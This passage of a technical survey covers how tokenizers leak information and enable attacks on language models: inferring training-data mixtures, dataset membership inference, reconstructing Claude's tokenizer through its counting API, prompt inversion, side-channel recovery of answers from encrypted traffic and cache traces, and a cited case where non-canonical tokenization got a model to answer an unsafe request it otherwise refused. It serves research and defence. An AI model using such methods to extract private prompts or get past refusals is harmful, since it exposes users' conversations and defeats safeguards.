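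Both discovered this with Anthropic's own counting service, so customers can notice a price rise without having the tokenizer. Playcode also sent paid requests to Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and the bills matched the predicted counts exactly. But Anthropic supplies both numbers, so the match shows only that they agree with each other. Customers also have to send Anthropic every text they want to count. Withholding a tokenizer therefore makes independent auditing harder, but it also protects information about the training data.

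### What the order of merges reveals

Each entry in a tokenizer's merge list was the most common pair at that step of training, so the list shows which pairs were frequent in the training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the list to estimate how much of the data was in each language and how much was code. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer merges a semicolon and a line break at step 52, which suggests that the data contained a lot of code.

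Suppose the training data was a mixture of English and Python code. An outsider has samples of both and counts how often three pairs occur in equal amounts of each:

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 20 | 5 |
| space + space | 1 | 25 |
| i + n | 15 | 10 |

Let a be the share of English. The mixture then contains "th" at a rate of 20a + 5(1 − a) and double spaces at a rate of a + 25(1 − a). If the tokenizer merged "th" first, the first rate must be at least as large as the second, so a is at least 0.513. Merging "th" doesn't change the counts of double spaces or "in", because the pairs have no characters in common. If the tokenizer merged double spaces next, ahead of "in", then a is at most 0.517. Together, the two merges imply that about 51.5% of the data was English.

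With n categories, the condition at each step is

α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p)

where αᵢ is the share of category i, m is the pair that the tokenizer merged, p is any other pair, and cᵢ counts how often a pair occurs in the sample of category i after all earlier merges.

The samples differ from the real training data, so some of these conditions will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the shares that minimise the total violation. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It can have tens of billions of conditions, so they start with a few and add others only when the current solution violates them. Solving it for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

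They tested the method on tokenizers that they had trained themselves, using 10 GB of text in known proportions for each. The table converts their results into typical errors, in percentage points per category:

| Mixture | Random guess | Best simpler method | Hayase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 12 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 10 programming languages | 12 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 sources: web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

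Languages are easiest to separate because they use different words, while English books and web pages mostly use the same ones. The samples also have to resemble the tokenizer's training data. When the tokenizers had been trained on web pages but the samples came from Wikipedia, the error for ten languages rose from 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points.

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to published tokenizers:

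| Tokenizer | Estimated training data |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% non-English text |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English text |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% non-English text |
| Gemma | 45.7% English, 28.4% other languages |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 38.8% English, 3.7% other languages |

These figures describe the data behind the tokenizer, which may differ from the data behind the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training data, but the estimate for its tokenizer's data is 23.1%. For Llama 3, Meta copied GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and added 27,744 of its own. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5% of the text behind the new merges was non-English, while Meta said only that non-English text made up more than 5% of the model's training data. A developer may well give non-English text extra weight in the tokenizer's data so that the tokenizer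 encodes it efficiently. The merge list is therefore good evidence of which languages and uses a developer had in mind, but weaker evidence of the model's exact training mixture.

### Testing for a particular dataset

Tong and colleagues use tokenizers for membership inference on whole datasets, such as all the pages of one website.

Their attacks look for tokens that would probably not exist without that dataset. One example is " davidjl", with a leading space, which is a single token in OpenAI's older tokenizers. Willison suggests it comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. The name is so rare elsewhere that GPT-4 couldn't repeat it and wrote strings such as "jndl" instead.

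The more accurate attack compares vocabularies:

1. Train 96 imitation tokenizers on similar data, some with the website included and some without.
2. Ignore every token that appears in both groups.
3. Measure how far each imitation's remaining tokens overlap with the target's. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of different tokens in the two sets together.
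4. Calculate ½ + ½(average overlap with the website) − ½(average overlap without it), and compare the result with a threshold.

If an imitation and the target each have four tokens left and share two of them, the two sets contain six different tokens, so the Jaccard index is 2/6, or 0.33. If that is the average with the website, and the average without it is 0.05, the result is 0.64. A value of 0.5 would mean including the website made no difference.

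A faster attack trains only one imitation tokenizer. It scores each rare token in the target's vocabulary by multiplying the share of the token's occurrences that come from the website by the negative logarithm of the token's overall frequency. The highest score decides the result. The attacker can't see the overall frequency but can estimate it from the token's position in the merge list, because tokens merged later are rarer. A token that makes up one in ten million tokens scores 14.5 if 90% of its occurrences come from the website, and 0.16 if only 1% do.

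For the experiments, Tong and colleagues took 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites and trained the target tokenizers on a random half of the websites. The last two columns are for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens:

| Attack | AUC, 80,000 tokens | AUC, 200,000 tokens | Members detected at 1% false positives | AUC for websites with 800 to 1,200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.693 | 0.771 | 34.6% | 0.882 |
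| Frequency estimate | 0.610 | 0.740 | 27.9% | 0.843 |
| Comparing merge orders | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.9% | Not reported |

Comparing whole merge orders doesn't work because one website barely affects the frequency of common pairs. Larger vocabularies are more vulnerable, probably because they have room for rarer strings. The attacks also take little compute, as training all 96 imitation tokenizers took about two and a quarter hours, or under two minutes each.

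This experiment chose its member websites at random, so membership isn't confounded with age, unlike in the Wikipedia benchmark used to test PETAL. A classifier using only the websites' words scored an AUC of 0.513, barely better than guessing. The results aren't directly comparable with PETAL's because a website contains far more text than a single passage.

It is less clear how well the attacks work on commercial tokenizers. Tong and colleagues, who presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, couldn't test this because companies don't disclose which websites they used. The attacker also needs a large sample of similar data. Even a correct result might not apply to the model, since some developers use other companies' tokenizers (ChatGLM uses one of OpenAI's).

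A company could reduce the leak by deleting rare tokens before publishing the tokenizer. Removing those that occurred fewer than 64 times lowered the best attack's AUC from 0.771 to 0.717, and each token then covered 0.5% less English text and 1.1% less code on average. Both effects are small, and the AUC was still 0.797 for websites with 800 to 1,200 pages.

### Reading Claude's tokens as they arrive

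An API can stream a model's answer, sending each piece of text as soon as it is ready. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, Rando and Tramèr found in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* that each piece seemed to be a single token. Anyone could find out how Claude split a text by asking it to repeat the text and recording the pieces.

To rule out the possibility that the pieces were just words, they asked for "asdfasdfasdf", which arrived in several parts. When they limited the answer to one token they got "as", and with a limit of two they got "asdf". They also compared the number of pieces with the number of output tokens that the API reported. The reported number was always three higher, which they thought might be due to markers at the beginning and end.

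This is the most direct evidence of Claude's token boundaries, but it depends on the model copying the text perfectly. It also shows how the model split the text when writing it, which may differ from how the tokenizer would encode it, as with "th" and "e" for "the" in the first section. Rando and Tramèr said it was unclear how faithful their method was, though they thought it was very likely a close approximation.

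### Counting tokens between two markers

In February 2026, a project called ctoc used Anthropic's token-counting service instead, as described in its technical report, *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter*. The service doesn't charge for each request, and it counts tokens without generating text, so the model's copying errors don't matter.

The count includes tokens that the API adds around each message. A message containing only "a" counts as 8, so 7 of those are probably overhead. At first, ctoc treated any string with a count of 8 as a single token. But the overhead is one token higher for messages that begin with a digit, so ctoc wrongly rejected 1,006 tokens, mostly three-digit numbers such as "916". The service also ignores line breaks at the end of a message, so a string of two tokens looked like one if the second was a line break.

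The solution was to put each string between two section signs (§), which don't merge with the text next to them:

tokens in s = count(§s§) − count(§§)

The string no longer comes first or last in the message, so its characters don't affect the overhead. In a check on 1,000 known tokens, this method was right at least 99.8% of the time.

The project tested 276,640 candidate strings and confirmed that 36,495 were single tokens for Claude. About 93% of these came from other companies' published tokenizers. GPT-4's was the best source, with about 46% of its candidates confirmed. Publishing one tokenizer therefore helps outsiders reconstruct another. According to *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0*, a fork of ctoc had tested about 485,000 candidates and confirmed 38,360 tokens, so testing 75% more candidates yielded only 5% more tokens.

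A list built this way probably leaves out many of the tokens that matter for membership inference, because a token that comes from one unusual website is unlikely to be in another company's vocabulary. But an attacker investigating one website doesn't need the whole list. They could test the site's rarest strings with the counting service. Keeping the tokenizer private therefore doesn't fully prevent this type of attack, although it does rule out the method of Hayase and colleagues, which needs the order of the merges.

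Without that order, ctoc can't reproduce the tokenizer's splits exactly. It estimates a text's token count by taking the longest known token at each position. The real count was about 99% of the estimate for English prose and 95% to 96% for code. The estimates were too high mostly because some tokens were missing from the list.

The technical report also describes a test for token boundaries. It claims that a position is a boundary if, and only if, the counts of the text before and after it add up to the count of the whole. In ordinary byte-pair encoding, a true boundary always passes this test, but a false one can pass too. Consider a tokenizer with three merges:

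1. h + e → he
2. t + h → th
3. e + n → en

The tokenizer encodes "hen" as two tokens, "he" and "n". The test correctly finds the boundary between them, because "he" and "n" encoded separately also give 1 + 1 = 2 tokens. But "h" and "en" give two tokens as well, so the test wrongly finds a second boundary inside the token "he".

### Exact counts with ctok

The most accurate reconstruction is Sander Land's *ctok* (2026), a program that calculates Claude's token counts offline. Version 1.4.0, from November 2026, covers two generations of tokenizer, one used by models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 and the other by Opus 4.7 and later models such as Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Land recovered 48,813 vocabulary pieces for the older tokenizer and 15,283 for the newer one. A smaller vocabulary would help explain why the newer tokenizer needs more tokens for the same text.

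The program first rewrites the text, adding markers for the beginnings and ends of words and for capital letters. Then it finds the smallest number of vocabulary pieces that can cover the result. It splits "hello, world" as follows:

| Models | Split | Tokens in the text | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 | hello · , · world | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 | h · ello · , · world | 4 | 11 | 15 |
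| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 | h · ello · , · world | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The first and last rows have the same total because the extra token in "hello" cancels out the smaller overhead. Anyone who looked only at the total could miss the change of tokenizer.

A separate measurement supports the overhead of 11 for Opus 4.7. Shortly after the model's release, kb.iter.ca's *New Claude tokenizer notes* (2026) recorded that a string of 80,000 x's counted as 80,011 tokens, as expected if each x is one token and the overhead is 11. The older tokenizer grouped x's in fours.

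The program's counts are remarkably accurate. Some of the texts used for testing had also helped Land find the vocabulary, while others were held out:

| Texts | Used to find the vocabulary | Exact counts, older tokenizer | Exact counts, newer tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 350 languages | Yes | 962,053 of 962,054 | 962,054 of 962,054 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 501 languages | Yes | 501 of 501 | 501 of 501 |
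| Rosetta Code, main sample | Yes | 1,741 of 1,741 | 1,741 of 1,741 |
| Rosetta Code, separate sample | No | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| MultiPL-E, 22 programming languages | No | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

The held-out texts are the better test, but there are only 272 of them, all related to programming. Even with no errors in 272 independent samples, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. It could be higher for ordinary prose, which the held-out texts don't cover.

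Land also reports that the program never undercounted in more than two million stored measurements for each tokenizer. That is surprising if Claude uses ordinary byte-pair encoding, which doesn't always find the shortest split. The three-merge tokenizer above encodes "then" as "t", "he" and "n", although "th" and "en" would also cover it. A program that looks for the shortest split would count two tokens instead of three. Since *ctok* never made such an error, Claude's tokenizer may also look for short splits, or differ from the standard procedure in some other way.

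### Why exact counts don't prove exact boundaries

A program can get every token count right and still put the boundaries in the wrong places. The number 12345 could be split into two tokens as "12" and "345" or as "123" and "45". The program uses the first split, grouping digits from the right, though according to its documentation this choice doesn't affect the count. In other cases where several splits are equally short, it picks the one with the longest first piece. It presents the result as one valid split, not necessarily Anthropic's exact one.

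Some splits have better support than others. Among two-piece splits, the program chooses the one with the longest first piece, so it would have split "hello" into "hell" and "o" if the newer tokenizer's recovered vocabulary had allowed it. It returned "h" and "ello", so no two-piece split with a longer first piece was available. But this assumes that the recovered vocabulary isn't missing any pieces and that the program adds the right markers to the text.

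The two reconstructions also define tokens differently. Half of ctoc's tokens begin with a space, so "hello" and " hello" are different entries. In *ctok*, a space between two words has no piece of its own, because the markers for the end of one word and the start of the next already imply it. Both predict the older tokenizer's counts fairly well, but they can't both describe how it works internally. Streamed output could help settle such questions, and the ctoc report suggests using Rando and Tramèr's method for this.

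### Degrees of tokenizer knowledge

"The attacker knows the tokenizer" can therefore mean several things. An attacker may know which strings are tokens (the vocabulary) without knowing the rules for splitting text into them. Those rules include more than the merges. For instance, Claude's tokenizers appear to treat some styles of quotation mark as the same character, so two slightly different texts could produce identical tokens.

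Token counts can't reveal token IDs, because swapping the IDs of two tokens would leave every count unchanged. Even someone with *ctok*'s whole vocabulary couldn't write down the sequence of numbers that Claude receives. Anthropic's tutorial *tokens and embeddings* describes a model as locked to its tokenizer. The model learns what each ID means during training, so the same tokens with different IDs would be gibberish to it.

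Special tokens, the reserved IDs that mark things such as the start of a user's message, can be unknown even when everything else is public. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the o200k_harmony tokenizer. According to *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), it has the same merges and splitting rules as o200k_base and differs only in its special tokens. The two therefore tokenize ordinary text the same way but differ on formatted conversations. In an example from a forum post about *OmniToken*, another tokenizer library, the marker that opens a message should have the single ID 200006, but software that treats it as ordinary text turns it into five tokens.

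An attacker also has to know which tokenizer the target uses. For GPT-6, the public evidence is again matching token counts, in this case with o200k_base on 31 inputs. This is stronger than the evidence for Claude's boundaries, because o200k_base is a complete tokenizer that OpenAI has used before, and a different tokenizer would be unlikely to give the same count on every input. But the counts would still match if OpenAI had renumbered the tokens.

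These kinds of knowledge can't be ranked on a single scale. Carlini and colleagues' attack on logits uses token IDs but doesn't require knowing the text they stand for, while a user of *ctok* has the text but not the IDs.

| Source of knowledge | Text of the tokens | Boundaries | Token IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tokenizer, if the target uses it | All | Exact for ordinary text | All |
| Logit bias, using IDs alone | None | None | Yes |
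| Rando and Tramèr's method | Tokens seen so far | As the model wrote them | None |
| ctoc | 36,495 tokens | Approximate | None |
| *ctok* | 48,813 or 15,283 pieces | One possible split | None |
| A single count from the counting service | None | None | None |

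## Why exact reconstruction depends on the tokenizer

A tokenizer consists of an encoding function, enc, which turns text into token IDs, and a decoding function, dec, which turns token IDs back into text. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, define an exact tokenizer as one that satisfies

dec(enc(t)) = t

for every text t. They don't require the reverse, enc(dec(s)) = s for every sequence of IDs s, and for tokenizers that merge characters it is usually false, as with the two ways of writing "the" in the first section. The sequences that do come back unchanged are the canonical ones, which the tokenizer itself produces. Anyone with the tokenizer can test a sequence by decoding it, encoding the result and comparing.

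"Recovering the prompt" can therefore mean recovering the original token IDs (token-level exact reconstruction), the exact original string (text-level exact reconstruction), or only the prompt's meaning (semantic reconstruction).

An attacker can recover either the exact text or the exact token IDs and still get the other wrong, so these three results don't form a single scale of difficulty with the IDs at the top.

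### The right text with the wrong IDs

Take a tokenizer with only three tokens, "a", "b" and "ab", whose IDs are 0, 1 and 2. Its one merge is a + b → ab. Four sequences decode to the text "abab":

| Tokens | IDs | Canonical |
|---|---|---|
| ab · ab | 2, 2 | Yes |
| ab · a · b | 2, 0, 1 | No |
| a · b · ab | 0, 1, 2 | No |
| a · b · a · b | 0, 1, 0, 1 | No |

Each "ab" can be one token or two, so a text made of n repeats of "ab" has 2^n possible token sequences. Ten repeats have 1,024, only one of which is canonical.

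Real vocabularies allow far more ways to split a text into tokens. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 ways to write the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10^267 ways to write the paper's own abstract. A program can count these without listing them all, by moving through the text from left to right and adding up the ways to reach each position. Take "abab" with the tokens "a", "b" and "ab". There is one way to reach the end of the first letter and two ways to reach the end of the second, either by adding "b" or by using "ab" from the start. The third letter can only be a separate "a", so the count stays at two. The fourth letter can again be a separate "b" or the end of "ab", so the count doubles to four.

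Now suppose an attacker's own vocabulary contains "a" and "b" but not "ab". They may recover "abab" perfectly, but they will write it as 0, 1, 0, 1, while the model received 2, 2. More output from the model won't help, because their vocabulary has no way to express the right answer. With the target's tokenizer, they could simply encode the text. An attacker who works from text therefore needs the target's tokenizer to get the exact IDs, but not, in principle, to get the exact text. (SipIt, which works from hidden states, recovers the IDs directly.)

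The output2prompt inverter recovered many of Llama-2's prompts exactly, even though it doesn't use Llama-2's tokenizer. To reconstruct the text exactly, the attacker's vocabulary only has to be able to represent every character in the prompt. The target model's tokenizer may still make the search easier, which experiments such as Suhail and colleagues' on previous-token prediction could test.

An attacker can't reliably guess the token IDs from the text alone. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though "Th" and "ing" are also tokens.

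Even the full merge list isn't always enough to reconstruct token IDs exactly, because tokenizers cut text into chunks before merging. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, when a text ends with "Hi," and two line breaks, GPT-2 encodes both breaks as one token, 628. If the letter "I" comes next, GPT-2 encodes each break separately as token 198. An attacker who has recovered only the beginning of a prompt may therefore get its last ID wrong.

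Joining two texts causes a similar problem. Suppose a company's instructions end in "a" and the user's message begins with "b". The model receives 0, 1 if the server encodes them separately, but 2 if it joins them first. An attacker with the whole text and the tokenizer would still have to know where the server split the text before encoding it. Chat formats usually put a special token between messages, which prevents such merges, but a tool's output may go straight into the model's own text. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) checked 8,564 places where a calculator's result was joined to a model's writing. Encoding the two parts together changed the tokens at 19 of these places, each time by merging an equals sign with the full stop or minus sign after it.

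### The right IDs with the wrong text

Some tokenizers normalise text before encoding it. If a tokenizer replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones, “yes” and "yes" produce the same IDs, and decoding returns the straight version whichever one the user typed. The condition dec(enc(t)) = t therefore fails for the curly version.

The tokenizer removes the difference between the two texts before the model runs. The model's computation depends only on the IDs, so both texts produce identical hidden states, logits and probabilities for every possible answer. An attacker who has the weights and every hidden state is therefore no more able to tell which text was entered than one who sees only the answer. The theorem that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states doesn't help, because it applies to different sequences of IDs, and these two texts share the same sequence.

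If three quarters of users type straight quotation marks, an attacker who always guesses straight ones will still be right three quarters of the time. The rest of the prompt might make the guess more accurate, since text pasted from a word processor is more likely to contain curly ones. But without such clues, no attack can exceed 75% text-level accuracy on these prompts, even if it recovers every token ID. A tokenizer that converted everything to lower case would erase much more information.

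Claude's tokenizers appear to normalise some quotation marks in this way. The loss is trivial for most purposes, but it matters for scoring attacks, because a strict character-by-character comparison would count some errors that no attacker could avoid.

Decoding can lose information too. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and a single emoji can take four bytes. If a model stops after three, the result isn't valid text. Vieira and colleagues point out that widely used libraries, including tiktoken, hide such errors. They may drop the incomplete bytes or show a replacement symbol, so different sequences of IDs can produce the same visible text. Encoding that text then gives the wrong IDs, even with the right tokenizer.

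### How often models depart from the canonical sequence

When a server encodes a text prompt in one piece, the result is a canonical token sequence. The model's answer may not be canonical, because the model generates one token at a time and can produce "a" and then "b" where the tokenizer would have used "ab". The model's training data contains only canonical sequences, but softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so every non-canonical sequence also has some probability.

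Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often this happens in German. The table gives the percentage of answers that weren't canonical:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from English | 6 | 18 |
| Correcting spelling | 10 | 19 |
| Rephrasing | 6 | 5 |
| School mathematics | 22 | 29 |

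Non-canonical output seems to be rarer in English. Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 answers per setting from four models on English arithmetic and school mathematics. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave non-canonical answers to 4.1% of the school problems, or 5.2% when the prompts used its chat format. In every other setting, the figure was below 0.4%. The two studies used different models, so language may not explain the whole gap. But Geh and colleagues found that most non-canonical text from the models they tested was code or in languages other than English.

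Longer answers are more likely to be non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues proved that, for the common types of tokenizer, once a sequence becomes non-canonical, it stays that way whatever tokens follow. Whitespace can be an exception, as with GPT-2's line breaks. If each token had a 0.1% chance of departing from the canonical sequence, 90% of 100-token answers would be canonical, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers. Models also repeat non-canonical splits. When GPT-4o mini first split a German word non-canonically, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases.

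A non-canonical answer usually differs from the canonical sequence in only a few places. In Dong and Qin's sample, such an answer had 2.6 differing tokens on average, and differing tokens made up at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. Someone who copies a model's answer and encodes it will therefore get nearly every token ID right, and usually all of them in English.

Chatzi and colleagues also detected the problem in closed models, whose APIs return text and a token count but not the IDs. They sent each prompt 100 times and looked for identical answers with different token counts. They found such pairs for the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested, but not for Google's. For GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and in Swahili produced a pair. Two customers can therefore pay different prices for the same text. One German sentence from Qwen2.5-7B took either 26 or 28 tokens,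 a difference of 7.7%. The largest differences they saw were around 15%.

A token count can help an attacker in the same way. If a model's answer is "abab" and the API reports three tokens, the answer can't be canonical, and only 2, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 remain. Choosing between them requires the model's probabilities. For longer texts, even the probabilities may not be enough in practice. Geh and colleagues proved that finding the most likely token sequence for a given text is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. When they ran their own search on progressively longer versions of a sentence, it always returned the canonical sequence, but its running time grew exponentially.

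However, the canonical sequence isn't always the best guess. For the rare word "Hypnopaturist", a model assigned 99.5% of the probability to the split "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" and only 0.04% to the canonical one, "Hyp", "nop", "atu", "rist".

A company could remove the ambiguity by blocking any token that would make the answer non-canonical. The answer's text and the tokenizer would then determine the token IDs, apart from complications such as incomplete characters. Vieira and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues independently proposed blocking these tokens. In Chatzi and colleagues' tests in German, quality scores fell by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were blocked.

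### How models handle non-canonical input

Although models train only on canonical sequences, many can read others. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models prompts that they had split at random into smaller tokens than usual, or into single characters. The table gives the share of each model's normal performance that it kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
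|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models generally answered in correctly tokenized text, however the prompt was tokenized. This ability seems to come from training on instructions and responses. Models without that training often understood a prompt split into characters but answered in garbled spelling, such as "haviin". The ability also varies between languages, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

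This makes token-level reconstruction from text outputs even harder. If a model answers in much the same way whether it receives the token "ab" or the tokens "a" and "b", its answers contain little evidence of which it received. Hidden states are more informative because the two sequences are different inputs to the model, so the injectivity theorem applies to them.

On some tasks, how text is split into tokens greatly affects a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

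How text is split into tokens can also affect safety. Dong and Qin cite earlier research in which a model refused an unsafe request in its canonical tokenization but answered a non-canonical tokenization of the same text. To exploit this, an attacker must send token IDs, because a server that accepts only text will encode the request canonically. The tokenizer therefore limits what the attacker can send as well as what they can recover.

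### Retokenization drift

Developers ran into the same mismatch when training models to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training program then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. To do this, it needs the exact tokens the model chose. But many agent programs communicate with the model through an API that returns only text, so the training program has to encode the text again.

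vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives an example. A model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the tokenizer later splits it into "HAV" and "ING". The training program then adjusts the probabilities of two tokens that the model never chose. *T1* (2026), which describes a system for training agents that use a computer terminal, defines token drift as exactly the failure of enc(dec(s)) = s.

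Keeping the token IDs solves this problem. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the IDs of both the prompt and the answer along with the text. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a training framework that stores the tokens of earlier answers and reuses them when the same text reappears in a later prompt. LMSYS (2026) uses the name Token-In-Token-Out for the general principle that the training program should evaluate the same tokens that the model received and generated.

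It is less clear how much harm the drift does. The vLLM post attributes unstable training to drift, but the post's definition includes changes to chat formats and tool calls, which often alter the text itself. Dong and Qin isolated the effect of tokenization by splitting some tokens without changing the text. Splitting about one token in 25 changed the resulting model update 56% as much as using entirely different data did. That is a large effect, but in their own count, at most one token in about 1,250 differed. They also trained pairs of models on school mathematics, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero.

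An API that returns token IDs gives outsiders a new kind of access. Each answer pairs pieces of text with their IDs, so a customer can gradually build up the vocabulary without downloading the tokenizer. This matters little for open-weight models, whose tokenizers are already public. The prompt's IDs are more sensitive, because vLLM returns them for the whole input after applying the chat format. A company that adds hidden instructions to its customers' messages would have to remove this field before passing the response on, or a customer could decode the instructions exactly.

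### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

The tokenizer can also help someone decode a model's answers without access to its API output. When a chat service streams an answer token by token, encryption hides the characters but not the size of each message. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network eavesdropper could work out the length of every token from the sizes of successive messages.

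In the three-token vocabulary, the token lengths 2, 2 can only come from "abab", because "ab" is the only token with two characters. The lengths 1, 1 could come from "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb". If the model's answer is canonical, an eavesdropper who knows the merge rule can rule out "ab", because the tokenizer would have encoded it as one token.

English is far more ambiguous. "I have an itchy rash." might arrive as tokens of 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1 characters, counting the leading spaces, but many other sentences have the same pattern. Weiss and colleagues consider the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", where the lengths show that the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are about 796,000 possible sentences.

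They therefore trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. The model used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next, and it learned an assistant's usual phrasing from sample conversations. An attacker can collect such samples from public datasets or by using the service, and can easily turn them into training examples because the tokenizer gives the token lengths for any text.

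The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and identified the topic of 53%. Only some of these reconstructions matched word for word. Weiss and colleagues demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It recovered the assistant's answers, not the users' prompts, though an answer often makes the question obvious.

The leak came from how the services sent their tokens, so they could fix it without changing the tokenizer or the model. The vulnerable services sent text without padding when Weiss and colleagues examined them. OpenAI later began adding a field of random characters to its API's streamed messages by default, to make the message sizes more uniform. A service can also send several tokens together, which hides their individual lengths but makes the text appear less smoothly.

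### Cache traces from decoding

Running a model on one's own computer avoids the network, but the output can still leak. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, reconstructed the output of locally run models by observing the decoding step, in which the computer looks up the text for each token ID in a table. The entries for different IDs are at different places in memory, and each lookup leaves a faint trace in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Another program on the same processor core can detect these traces without special privileges.

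A single trace reveals little about a token, because the cache has only 64 distinguishable regions. Phi-3-mini has about 32,000 tokens, or 500 per region on average, and Llama 3 has about 128,000, or 2,000 per region. A program that tried to identify tokens from single traces was right less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues again trained a language model to find plausible text that fitted the whole sequence of traces.

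The table gives the percentage of reconstructions that another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged equivalent in meaning to the original. The ranges cover different computers and software:

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers, general conversation | 84–87 | 57–75 |
| Whole answers, medical questions | 90–93 | 60–81 |
| First 32 tokens, general conversation | 55–62 | 26–45 |
| First 32 tokens, newer Intel processor | 38 | 32 |
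| First 32 tokens, live OpenClaw agent | 30 | Not tested |

These figures overstate how well the attacks work. One reconstruction counted as a success turned a sentence about the shared symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. Only the last row comes from a complete attack on a running system, OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. For the other rows, the researchers matched recorded traces to the tokens of existing answers. Still, some reconstructions were word for word, and 30% on a live system is enough to expose private conversations.

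This attacker doesn't need to know the vocabulary in advance. They send the model their own prompts, record the traces that its answers leave, and learn which tokens tend to produce which traces. In one test, about 250 queries over six minutes were enough to reach nearly the full success rate. This mapping works only until the program restarts, because the table then moves in memory. Restarting often or shuffling the table forces the attacker to learn the mapping again. Preventing two programs from sharing a processor core blocks the attack completely, but it can slow the computer by 25% to 35%.

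## Previous-token prediction and the semi-black-box label

Previous-token prediction (PTP), which Suhail and colleagues introduced in July 2026, works from a single text answer, without logprobs or weights. They call this a "strict black-box setting" in the main text of their paper, but acknowledge in an appendix on "semi-black-box assumptions" that recovering the prompt's exact token IDs requires access to the target's tokenizer. That access may also make the prompt's text easier to find.

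### Training a model to write backwards

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Previous-token prediction (PTP) trains a second model, the inverse model, to predict each token from the ones after it. If the text ends in "cup of tea", the inverse model might predict "a" before it, and "poured" before that. The attacker can give the inverse model an answer and have it generate the question backwards, starting from the last token.

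The inverse model learns this from samples of the target's writing. For every token in the vocabulary, the attacker has the target continue from that token alone, with no instructions, until the text is 256 tokens long. One of these texts began with "Additionally" and continued with a question about the health benefits of chocolate. Each pass through the vocabulary is one epoch, and the target writes new texts every epoch, so the inverse model rarely trains on the same one twice. Suhail and colleagues sampled from the five most likely tokens at each step, with a temperature of 0.9 and top-p of 0.95. They also tried texts of 64 and 128 tokens, but longer ones worked better.

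The attacker reverses each text and trains the inverse model with ordinary next-token prediction, because the next token in the reversed text is the previous token in the original. The attacker has to tokenize the text before reversing it. The toy tokenizer from the first section encodes "this" as "th" and "is", with the IDs 5 and 7, so the reversed sequence is 7, 5. Reversing the letters first would give "siht". None of the tokenizer's merges apply to that string, so it would become four single-letter tokens with the IDs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the inverse model would learn from tokens that weren't in the original sequence.

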